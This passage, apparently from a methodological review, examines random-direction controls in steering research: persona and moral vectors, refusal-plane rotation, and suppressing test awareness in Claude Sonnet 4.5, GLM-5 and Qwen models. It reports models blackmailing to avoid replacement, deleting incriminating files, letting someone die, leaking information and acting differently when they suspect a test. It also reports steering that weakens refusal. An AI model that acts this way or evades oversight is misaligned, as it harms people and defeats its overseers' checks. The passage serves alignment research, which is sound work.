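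The share of random directions that passed was 72% at the earliest layer, 60% at the next and 40% at the latest. So the gate, which tests whether anything happens, hardly separates meaningful directions from random ones. This makes sense because a strong push that is the same for every text is likely to change many texts in similar ways, and the judge was checking for similarities. The researchers could even name the effects of some random directions, labelling one "Burdens" and another "Simplification".

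The results differed when the researchers looked for one particular effect. They called a direction Assistant-inducing if it gave other characters the Assistant's habits, made the model comment on its task, or made a character describe itself as an AI. One such feature made role-play characters comfort the user. Of the 529 real features that passed all the filters, 15 were Assistant-inducing, and none of the 86 random directions that passed the gate were. Steering along a random direction can easily change a text in some consistent way, but it rarely produces an effect that researchers specified beforehand.

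The sample is small even with all three layers pooled. If the 15 Assistant-inducing directions had been drawn at random from all 615, all 15 would have been real features about 10% of the time. This calculation ignores differences between layers: Assistant-inducing features were most common at the earliest layer, where more random directions passed than at any other. Comparing real and random directions within each layer lowers the probability to about 4%.

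The difference is much clearer for narrative effects, such as more vivid and poetic language, which appeared with 92 real features but only one random direction. However, at the earliest layer, random directions changed the tone of the text slightly more often than real features did (8% against 5%).

All of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the researchers selected the real features with filters they didn't apply to the random directions. Before steering, a real feature had to be active in enough texts and behave differently for the Assistant, the roles and the stories. Most features also had to stay active when the researchers reworded the prompts. The real features were therefore already linked to differences between speakers, so some of them could be expected to bring out the Assistant. The experiment can't separate the benefit of being an SAE feature from the benefit of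 this selection.

The labels are another weak point. Danilov and colleagues checked the language model's judgements on 191 texts. The model found 98% of the effects that a human annotator found, and 90% of the effects it reported were correct. But this check only tested whether a text showed an effect. People then decided whether the effect counted as narrative, Assistant-inducing or something else, and the description of the control doesn't mention hiding from them which directions were random. Someone who knows that a direction is random may be less inclined to label its effect Assistant-inducing.

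A second experiment used a harder control, 40 random SAE features. It tested 11 narrative features that seemed to make the model more like the Assistant when the researchers steered against them. The researchers drew a line in activation space from the Assistant's average to the average of the roles, and measured how far each feature moved the model along it. They then used the random features to estimate how much movement to expect from a feature's cosine with the line, and subtracted that amount.

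At the layer where each narrative feature had its largest effect, the remaining movement was 1.0 to 3.7 times the standard deviation among random features. If the random effects follow a normal distribution, about one random feature in six would exceed one standard deviation, so the weakest of the 11 narrative features are not unusual. The paper also reports p-values below one in a million at most layers, but these come from a test across 40 prompts and show that a feature's effect is consistent from prompt to prompt. A random feature's effect may be just as consistent.

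### Moral vectors and the spread between random draws

*GEMS* (Deng, 2026) tested directions for three moral positions: utilitarian calculation, sacrificing a few to save a larger system, and procedural justice. Another three concerned communication: empathy, accountability and minimalism. Each direction was computed from a single pair of texts, as the average activation on a statement of the position minus the average activation on a neutral task.

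Deng added three directions at a time to Qwen3.5-4B across 12 layers. The method makes the directions perpendicular to each other and to the current output of the attention heads, then mixes them into that output without changing its length. The random directions, drawn three times with different seeds, went through the same steps at the same strengths.

The measure was the probability of certain words. For each position, Deng picked the 50 tokens that its direction raised most on three prompts. Deng then counted how many of 50 prompts gave these tokens a higher probability when all three directions were active. On average, the count was 77% for the chosen directions and 48% for the random ones. Separating the two topics shows a larger difference for the moral directions:

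| Directions | Chosen | Random draw 1 | Random draw 2 | Random draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral positions | 85% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| Communication | 69% | 47% | 45% | 65% |

The moral directions beat all three random draws by at least 30 points. For communication, one random draw came within four points of the chosen directions and beat them on two of the three word lists, empathy and minimalism.

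The random draws varied even more on single word lists. The tokens for utilitarian calculation became more likely on 38 of 50 prompts with one draw but on only 5 of 50 with another. Six of the 18 random results differ significantly from 50% at the 5% level if we treat the prompts as independent. We would expect about one if random directions had no consistent effect. A random direction can therefore make the same words consistently more or less likely across prompts.

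It is also unclear whether the word lists were fair to the random directions. Deng describes the random control as using the identical pipeline, but reports its results under the names of the chosen positions. If the random directions were tested on the tokens chosen for the real ones, they were at a disadvantage, because the real directions had already raised those tokens on other prompts. A fair comparison would give each random direction its own list, picked in the same way.

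The effects were small. The tokens for sacrificing a few became more likely on 88% of prompts, but their average probability fell slightly because a few large decreases outweighed many small increases. The test shows a shift in vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the model made different moral choices.

### Why many vectors can have the same effect

A persona vector that beats every random direction may still be only one of many that work. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can never single out one steering vector. Let o(h) be the logits that the model computes from an activation h. For a small push along v with strength α,

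o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of h. Now suppose that the later layers ignore some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0. The set of all such directions is called the null space of J. Adding v₀ to the steering vector then leaves the logits unchanged:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Any multiple of v₀ works as well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. They can point in very different directions from v. If the logits depend only on the first two coordinates of an activation, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same effect, though their cosine is only 0.20.

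The argument is sound if there is such a direction v₀, but a real model may not have one. Models have far more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so every direction could affect at least one logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the effective rank of J is often low, meaning that many directions have only a small effect. If v₀ is one of these directions and isn't too long, v and v + v₀ have almost the same effect.

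J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ has to be in its null space for every prompt. If each prompt's output depended on 60 of 4,096 dimensions, and these dimensions were unrelated between prompts, about 70 prompts would be enough to leave no shared null space. In practice the dimensions probably overlap a good deal, but the proof doesn't show that a shared null space exists.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tried to estimate its size from activations on 200 prompts. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they found noticeable variation in only 59 of 4,096 dimensions. They measured where activations vary, and they acknowledge that they didn't verify that the output is sensitive to the same dimensions. The number of prompts could also limit the estimate, because if each prompt supplied one activation, the activations could span at most 200 dimensions in any model.

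### Adding random directions to a steering vector

To test the argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath built difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each vector v, they drew ten random unit vectors perpendicular to it. They compared texts steered with v alone to texts steered with v plus a random vector, using 100 prompts and automatic classifiers. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

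The average difference was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the study's cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible difference. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. They exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

These results show that steering tolerates some added noise. The added vectors had length one, so the relative amount of noise depends on the length of v. If v had length 10, for instance, the sum would still have a cosine of 0.995 with v, and almost any theory would predict the same behaviour.

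The results also don't show that the added vectors have no effect on the model. These vectors were perpendicular to v but didn't come from the null space. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vector as long as v and measured the logits directly. Adding it changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had. Part of this change may be a harmless equal shift of all logits, but the logits were clearly not identical.

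They emphasize that replacing v with a random vector of equal length changed the logits more than adding one did. The change from adding was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the change from replacing in Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.68 times as large in Llama. But we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 from geometry alone. If v and the random vector are perpendicular and both have length 1, adding the random vector moves the activation by 1, while replacing v with it moves the activation by √2, and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. This is enough to explain the Qwen ratios, but most of the Llama ratios are lower.

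Another comparison used the first principal component of the activations as the steering vector. For sentiment in Llama, its cosine with the difference-in-means vector was −0.54, yet the steered texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as striking evidence that different vectors can be equivalent. But if one vector makes texts more positive, a vector pointing partly the opposite way should normally make them more negative. The small difference may just mean neither vector changed sentiment much.

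The equivalence was also weaker in their test of different topics and genres. On the original kind of prompt, adding a random vector produced a Cohen's d of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores. This explanation is doubtful because Cohen's d divides the difference in means by the standard deviation, so greater variance should make d smaller for the same difference.

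### Beating random directions does not make a vector unique

Even without an exact null space, there is a simple reason why a winning vector has many rivals. Let g be the gradient of a trait score, so that a small push v changes the score by g·v. If v beats random directions because they have almost no effect, then g·r ≈ 0 for a typical random direction r. It follows that

g·(v + r) ≈ g·v

The mixture v + r therefore raises the score about as much as v does, and the match gets closer as the effects of random directions get weaker. So the weakness that lets v beat random directions also guarantees that a huge number of other vectors have the same effect as v.

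Matching the length changes this only partly. If v and r are perpendicular unit vectors, v + r has length √2. Scaling it back to length one leaves 71% of v's effect, which could still be far more than any random direction achieves. Two such mixtures made with different random directions have a cosine of about 0.5. Researchers who found only these two vectors could easily mistake them for two separate mechanisms for the same trait.

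This may explain the three evil vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues built from descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosine similarities between them are a little below 0.5, about what one would expect if each contained the same useful direction plus something specific to its format. Steering with them raised the average evil score from 1.8 to 15.9, 21.0 and 15.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing their shared part and steering with the rest would show whether the shared part is responsible for these increases.

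Vectors with similar scores can affect behaviour differently, because a judge's single score for evil doesn't distinguish between kinds of evil. The vector from dialogues produced very little sadism but more harm in the name of an ideal, while the vector from descriptions produced more evil from wounded pride.

Persona vectors also change direction during training. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished chat model. An effect on the finished model is therefore not enough to show whether a persona vector is an early version or the final one.

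To single out one vector, researchers need a requirement beyond its effect on the output. They could choose the shortest vector with a given effect. In the linear approximation for a single prompt, this vector is unique and equals v minus its component in the null space. It would be the most efficient vector for steering, but the model might represent the trait along a different direction without steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest other requirements, such as sparsity or having the same effect in different settings, but they didn't test whether any of these recovers a unique direction.

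## Harmlessness and awareness of being tested

Harmlessness is easier to score than a persona if the test is only whether a model refuses a harmful request. It is harder to tell whether the model would behave as well if it didn't suspect a test. Researchers have used steering to study both questions. In their controls, some random directions did nothing, while others changed behaviour about as much as the chosen ones.

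### Random axes in a refusal plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, controlled refusal by rotating activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. The plane's first axis, b₁, is a difference-in-means direction computed from 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions. They computed one such direction at two points in every layer and kept the one most similar to the rest. The second axis, b₂, is the direction along which these candidates vary most, made perpendicular to b₁. If p is the part of an activation h that lies in the plane, steering to an angle θ gives

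h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ · (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

The rotated part points towards refusal at 0° and directly away from it at 180°. Vu and Nguyen tested angles 10° apart on 104 new harmful requests, in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All six tended to refuse on one side of the circle and comply on the other, though the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B.

They then kept the refusal direction but replaced b₂ with a random direction. In most models, steering became weaker and less smooth. Qwen2.5-7B remained easy to steer, and Llama-3.2-3B still responded clearly but refused at different angles than before. With two random axes, steering had little or no effect in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, behaviour changed erratically from angle to angle, and many answers were incoherent or off topic.

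The refusal plane did better than the fully random planes, but the random planes may have failed largely because rotating activations in them hardly changed the activations. A rotation can move an activation by at most twice the length of its projection onto the plane. In 3,584 dimensions, a random plane contains on average 2/3,584 of an activation's squared length, so the projection is only about 2.4% as long as the activation, and even a half-turn moves the activation by less than 5% of its length. If an activation had a cosine of 0.3 with the refusal direction, a half-turn in the refusal plane would move it by at least 60% of its length.

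The method also rotates only activations with a positive component along the first axis. If that axis were random, the method would leave about half of the activations unchanged.

The plane with one random axis is a better match because it still contains the refusal direction, so rotating in it moves the activations much further. But it tests only the second axis, b₂. At 180°, the rotated part points away from refusal in both planes, so any difference there must come from b₂.

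Vu and Nguyen describe a single random plane and don't say how many they drew. With one draw, beating the random plane in one model gives a p-value of 1/2. If they drew a new plane for each model, the refusal plane would beat the random one in all six by chance one time in 64, which is decent evidence that the refusal plane matters in at least some of them.

### Refusal can fall by accident

Researchers have found in other work that steering along random directions or SAE features can weaken refusal to a similar degree, so the null hypothesis for harmlessness should not be zero effect. We can expect this because, if a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, a random change can raise that rate by at most one percentage point but could lower it by up to 99.

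Scoring can also make a damaged model look compliant. Vu and Nguyen counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a garbled answer without such a phrase did not count as a refusal. They also used two classifiers for harmful content, which guard better against this error.

Vectors for other traits could weaken refusal too. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) studies how steering with vectors for traits such as openness and hallucination, which have no explicit link to refusal, interferes with a model's resistance to attacks. A refusal direction therefore has to beat other directions that disturb the model equally, including some built from real text.

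### Suppressing awareness of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A low rate of bad behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to find out whether the model's good behaviour depended on noticing this.

The main test used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios in which the model can do something unethical. In one, it works for a company that has been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and it can delete the incriminating files while nobody is logging its actions. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios and never took a misaligned action.

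Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested and subtracted each one separately at every token. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of these ten had become more active on alignment tests during training. The other six came from less systematic searches, for example among features that were active when the model mentioned a test.

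The remaining four were contrast vectors. Anthropic computed each one by subtracting the last-token activation for one short prompt from that for another. One pair of prompts contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one, and another contrasted an AI being tested with an AI having a conversation.

Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention the test significantly less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though for most vectors the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features. These also reduced mentions of the test, but by less, and they led to no misaligned actions.

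### What ten random features can establish

Anthropic treats the control as evidence against the idea that any sufficiently strong push makes the model misbehave. It is good evidence that not every such push does, since ten random pushes of the same length did not. But some random features might. If 26% of all features led to misaligned actions, a sample of ten would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

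If a single vector chosen in advance beats ten random ones, the p-value is 1/11. The vector that produced the 8–9% result was the best of 14, which makes its rank even less informative. If chosen and random vectors were equally good, the best of all 24 would be a chosen one 14 times out of 24.

The number of chosen vectors that had any effect is more informative. Suppose that seven of the 24 vectors led to misaligned actions. If the labels "chosen" and "random" made no difference, all seven would be among the 14 chosen vectors about 1% of the time. With only four such vectors, the chance would be about 9%. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because several of the chosen vectors concern fiction and may be near copies of each other, and because Anthropic picked some SAE features for their resemblance to the contrast vectors.

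Small differences between the vectors mean little, because a difference of one percentage point is only one of the 100 scenarios. Using 100 scenarios also doesn't make up for having only ten random features.

The control also suits some of the chosen vectors better than others. Anthropic scaled the SAE features to a common length, a fixed multiple of the average activation's length, but multiplied the contrast vectors by a common coefficient, so their lengths varied. One contrast vector comes from two sentences that differ by a single word, while another comes from a description of a test and a nearly empty prompt, so their lengths could easily be very different. Comparison with the random features therefore can't rule out that a contrast vector worked because it was longer.

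Even among the SAE features, vectors of equal length may disturb the model by different amounts. Anthropic tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without seriously degrading the text, and excluded garbled transcripts. It acknowledges that the field needs more systematic ways to set strength and assess damage. In the file-deletion scenario, suppressing the testing-versus-conversation vector led the model to delete the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that the suppression may simply have made the model reason less well.

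Four of the chosen features had become more active on alignment tests, but a random feature may not be active in these scenarios at all. Subtracting a feature removes something the model was using if the feature is active, but otherwise moves the activation somewhere unusual. A stricter control would use random features that are typically as active in the honeypots as the chosen ones, which would separate the effect of a feature's meaning from the effect of its involvement in the task.

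The vectors might also represent good behaviour, as well as awareness of being tested. Subtracting them would then make the model behave worse even if awareness had no effect. Anthropic can't rule this out, but considers it less likely because the contrast prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't appear to represent ethics. This argument assumes that you can predict which behaviours a contrast will affect from its meaning.

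### Different tests, different effects

When Anthropic repeated the experiment on other tests, the effect on misaligned actions was much less consistent than the effect on mentions of the test.

| Test | Unsteered model mentions the test | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
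| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The research sabotage test had 50 prompts, so a few percent means one or a few cases. If awareness alone had kept the model from misbehaving, we would expect suppressing it to have the largest effect here, since the model mentioned the test every time. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40% of the sabotage tests and about 11% of the honeypots, so the newer model still misbehaved less often than the older one even under the most effective suppression. This suggests that much of the improvement between the two models didn't depend on noticing tests, or at least not on anything these vectors removed.

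An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering. It mentioned tests less often and occasionally misbehaved even without steering. Subtracting almost any of the vectors stopped it from mentioning tests at all, and in some conditions it misbehaved in the honeypots more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

In another experiment, an AI auditor tried to get the final model to behave badly over several turns. Anthropic used 50 sets of instructions and weaker steering, because the strength used in the honeypots damaged the model here. At least two vectors, the "Fake or suspicious content" feature and the fictional-versus-real contrast, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects clearly exceeded the spread of effects from random SAE features. This comparison is better than the one in the honeypots because the random features had measurable effects, but picking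 the strongest effects again favours the chosen vectors. In most of the new bad behaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

### A vector about bookshelves in GLM-5

The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, repeated this type of experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Smith's AI-generated news report, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes the results but doesn't give the blackmail rates.

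The team used the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment tests, in which an AI agent can use compromising information about an executive to avoid being replaced. They steered at all layers at once with vectors built from pairs of sentences, which for the intended vectors contrasted evaluation with real use. They tested the steered model on mathematics and calling software functions to check for general damage.

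For controls, they built many vectors in the same way from contrasts unrelated to tests or ethics. One pair was "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top" instead of "bottom". According to Smith, this vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector built to suppress awareness of being tested. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it never did, and it often remarked that it was in a test.

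General damage to the model can't easily explain why reversing the direction of steering also reverses the effect. Averaging many such controls would hide these effects, so an intended vector's effect has to exceed the spread of the controls' effects. In GLM-5, it apparently didn't exceed the effect of even this one control.

Unrelated vectors serve as controls by showing how much an arbitrary contrast changes the behaviour. If they change it a lot, the claim about the intended vector should be weaker. Smith concludes that laboratories should rely less on these controls because the vectors aren't neutral, but that is a reason to keep them, since dropping them would hide the effect of arbitrary contrasts.

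The result also undermines the argument that a contrast is unlikely to carry good or bad behaviour if its prompts don't mention any, because the bookshelf sentences don't mention any either. Still, awareness of being tested may play a role in GLM-5. The bookshelf vector moved blackmail and remarks about the test in opposite directions, as one would expect if it happened to point partly along a direction for test awareness. Even a modest overlap could be enough, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy. Projecting the intended direction out of the bookshelf vector and steering again would test this. If blackmail no longer changed, the overlap would be responsible.

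Other results are harder to explain simply. The effect didn't always grow steadily with strength. A single vector could also make the model mention the test less often and misbehave less often when it didn't mention it. The team believes Anthropic's experiments probably do show models behaving better because they notice a test, but wants more work before anyone relies on the results. Two further vectors, which changed the apparent purpose of the test instead of hiding it, looked at least as effective in preliminary results.

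### Why the controls disagree

Ten random features had no effect on misaligned actions in Claude's honeypots, while a vector about bookshelves had a large effect on blackmail in GLM-5. The simplest explanation is that Claude was much further from misbehaving, so the same push would change its rate of misaligned actions much less. Suppose a random push raises the log-odds of a misaligned action by 2 in both models. An unsteered rate of 27% would rise to 73%, but a rate of 0.1% would rise only to about 0.7%, and 100 scenarios would then contain no misaligned action about half the time. Consistent with this explanation, the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which already misbehaved occasionally, responded more strongly to the chosen vectors.

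The controls also differed in kind, since the bookshelf vector came from the same procedure as the intended vectors, unlike the random SAE features. Running both kinds of control in both models would show how much this matters.

A small experiment on a third model suggests that the kind of control isn't the whole explanation. *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a vector in Qwen3.6-27B that contrasts an answer graded by a script with one graded by a human. A reader rebuilt the vector and compared it with a random Gaussian vector of equal length. The reader also split the contrast into two parts, who grades the answer and whether the grader rewards correctness or overall quality. The table shows how often the model let someone die or leaked confidential information in Agentic Misalignment scenarios when steered at strengths of −0.3 and +0.3.

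| Vector | Murder, −0.3 / +0.3 | Leaking, −0.3 / +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Script versus human grader | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% |
| Who grades | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% |
| What the grader rewards | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% |

Reversing the random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 points, compared with 58 for the chosen vector. For murder, the random vector changed the rate by 18 points and the chosen one by 70. The chosen vector therefore clearly beat the random one on murder but only narrowly on leaking. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs per condition. If so, sampling noise can't explain a gap of 46 points. A single random vector isn't enough to tell how typical its effect is, but this result shows that even an isotropic direction can have a large effect on this kind of test. At strengths of ±0.1 the random vector gave rates between 62%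 and 78%, so the unsteered model probably misbehaved often too, which means steering could either raise or lower its rate.

Splitting the vector also tests it against a rival concept. The part about what the grader rewards changed the murder rate by 70 points, the same as the full vector. So the effect doesn't require a contrast between machines and humans, even though the post's title attributes it to automated grading.

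Differences in steering strength may also explain the disagreement. The random vector's effects in Qwen3.6 were much larger at a strength of 0.3 than at 0.1. Steering at every layer can also add up. If each of 40 layers adds 5% of an activation's length in the same direction, and nothing later cancels it, the total is twice the activation's length. Two experiments with similar coefficients can therefore push a model by very different amounts if one steers at a single layer and the other at all of them.

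A direction's meaning may change as steering gets stronger. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt optimized the vector to do this, so ordinary contrast vectors may be more consistent. But the experiment shows that such directions exist, which makes a comparison at only one strength less convincing. Studies should test chosen and random vectors over the same range of strengths and measure KL divergence at each.

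The honeypots also put Claude in 100 different situations, so a vector that happened to work in only one of them could affect only 1% of the results. The GLM-5 experiment used one blackmail scenario. A vector that interacts with some detail of that scenario could change the blackmail rate a great deal without making the model worse in general. Testing the bookshelf vector on a hundred different situations would show whether this happened, which repeated runs of the same scenario cannot do.

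A model with a known reaction to tests could help separate these explanations. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained on documents saying that it uses type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector then made it act as if deployed even during evaluation. Because type hints have nothing to do with ethics, if bookshelf vectors also stopped the model from using them during evaluation, the vectors would probably be interfering with its recognition of tests. If they didn't, their effect on blackmail would more likely have another cause.

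### Later Claude models

Anthropic continued to use this method, with varying results. It steered Claude Opus 4.5 only at the middle layer, according to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*. The model mentioned tests less often but hardly misbehaved more. Steering at a single layer may have been too weak to show whether awareness of being tested affects misbehavior, since the model still mentioned some tests.

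Training may be another reason for the difference. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling the honeypots. The vectors may therefore have stopped Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing a familiar type of exercise, rather than from recognizing tests in general. A comparison with random features can't show which of these happened, but a comparison with vectors that contrast familiar and unfamiliar exercises might.

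*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from the model's system card reporting that suppression modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. The passage also suggests an innocent explanation: wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, including by real users. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a similar pattern, with more cooperation with misuse but little change in deception or power-seeking. Given the GLM-5 result, a modest increase is convincing only if vectors from unrelated contrasts, applied at the same layers and strength, produce a smaller increase in the same audits.

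This question matters more as models become more aware of tests. In Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts showed internal signs of test awareness linked to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% in three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behavior.

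## Removing and injecting a persona subspace

Steering shows what effects a direction can have when added to a model's activations, while projecting the direction out shows whether the model's behavior depends on it. The usual control, projecting out an equal number of random directions, comes from research on grammar. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses grammatical information to predict words.

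Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. They projected out the directions it used, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Each round removes as many directions as the property has labels, so removing grammatical relations, which have 41 labels, took 738 directions. Removing that many directions could harm the model regardless of what they meant. The researchers therefore concluded that BERT uses a property only in cases where removing its directions did more damage than removing random ones.

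| Property removed | Directions | Word accuracy without chosen directions | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, fine | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal. Removing the chosen directions lowered it more than removing random ones for four of the six properties. Removing grammatical relations caused the largest drop, 87 points, but most of that may come from removing nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, since removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points.

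### Too many directions or too few

Matching the number of directions can fail as a control when the number is large, because the random directions may span more dimensions than the chosen ones. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and needed 779 directions for grammatical relations. This time, removing random directions did more damage, leaving an accuracy of 4.7% compared with 8.7% for the chosen ones. The space has only 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions span all of it and removing them leaves nothing. The chosen directions must have partly duplicated each other, so removing them left some of the space intact.

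Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried a more precise method that removes one difference-in-means direction per label. It needed only 12 to 45 directions. Removing them lowered accuracy to between 65% and 87%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%.

With so few directions, however, random removal is very easy to beat. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tested 472 combinations of concept and model, with ten random directions for each. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, about 2,550 times the median for a random direction. The ratio is large mainly because a random direction captures only about 1/d of the separation, where d is the number of dimensions. In 4,000 dimensions, any direction that removes two-thirds of the separation would give a ratio of about 2,700.

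A chosen direction can also fail this test even though the model uses the information it encodes. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed the directions that encoded the correct answer, one model's accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.2%, probably because other directions carried the same information. When they instead kept only a few random directions, the results varied so much that three directions could match the full model or do far worse. They concluded that a single random baseline can be misleading.

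### A persona subspace that exists before the bad training

Nadaf used random subspaces to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when a model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

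Nadaf's explanation is that the model already represents what kind of author is writing, and that bad examples shift this representation towards a reckless author. If so, the subspace should exist before the bad training, so Nadaf extracted it from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read identical responses after prompts that described either a reckless or a cautious author. For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), twelve pairs of prompts and 24 layers gave 288 differences in average activation. The rank-4 subspace for a domain is spanned by the four perpendicular directions that capture most of these differences.

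The resulting persona subspaces overlap between domains 657 times as much as random ones do (0.513 compared with 0.00078), and the overlap is between 0.479 and 0.545 for all six pairs of domains. But style subspaces overlap even more (0.801) and topic subspaces nearly as much (0.455), so the ratio isn't evidence of anything special about personas.

The overlap between the shared persona and style subspaces is more informative. It was only 0.182, below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance. To check this, Nadaf shuffled the labels of the four persona and four style subspaces and recalculated the overlap, which gave a p-value of 0.015. That is close to the lowest possible value, because there are only 70 ways to split eight subspaces into two groups of four. Persona and style seem to be different subspaces, but the overlap doesn't show whether either affects behaviour.

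### Projecting it out during training

Nadaf trained the model on risky financial advice while projecting a rank-4 persona subspace out of the residual stream at layers 18, 24 and 30. The projection applied to every token throughout training and was switched off before testing. A second language model then rated each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled text.

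| Projected out during training | Misaligned answers on other topics | Reckless answers on the trained topic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of rank 4 | 27.5% | 89.4% |

The misalignment rates come from three training runs per condition, with 2,100 answers to 83 groups of questions. The random subspace had 0.7% of the persona subspace's effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.0% to 7.6%. The persona subspace also prevented misalignment when Nadaf trained on advice about extreme sports (0.0% instead of 25.9%) and when training lasted twice as long (0.02% instead of 25.3%).

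The persona subspace overlaps with the Assistant direction that Lu and colleagues described (average cosine 0.565), so the projection might have damaged the model's default Assistant character. Nadaf removed this overlap from the subspace and repeated the training, and the rate of misaligned answers was still 0.0%.

Projecting out the subspace only after training had a much smaller effect. In a published model that others had made misaligned, it lowered the rate from 27.9% to 17.7%, compared with 28.2% when a random subspace was projected out. The persona subspace therefore seems to matter more for learning the bad behaviour than for producing it, although the effect may also be smaller because projecting at three layers is a weaker intervention on a finished model.

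### The training no longer worked

Projecting out the subspace also stopped the model from giving any reckless financial advice, which was the behaviour the training was meant to teach. Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points for any loss on the trained task. The method would be much more interesting if it had preserved this narrow behaviour and only prevented it from spreading.

Nadaf points out that this loss isn't independent evidence, because both columns of the table depend on the same alignment score. Anything that makes all answers more aligned will eliminate reckless financial advice too. For the same reason, it means little that a model trained on harmless data kept 100% of its trained behaviour under the projection. Another of Nadaf's tests, which measures whether a model can still portray a bad character when asked, could have helped, but Nadaf didn't run it on this model.

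Another explanation is possible because the projection was switched off before the test. The model may have learned to give reckless advice while the persona component was always zero. At test time the component returned, perhaps along with the model's usual caution. The weights would then still hold what the model had learned, but the test would not detect it. Testing the model with the projection left on would help to check this. The random subspace is unlikely to reveal such a problem, because its projection removes almost nothing and switching it off therefore has little effect.

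### Injecting the subspace

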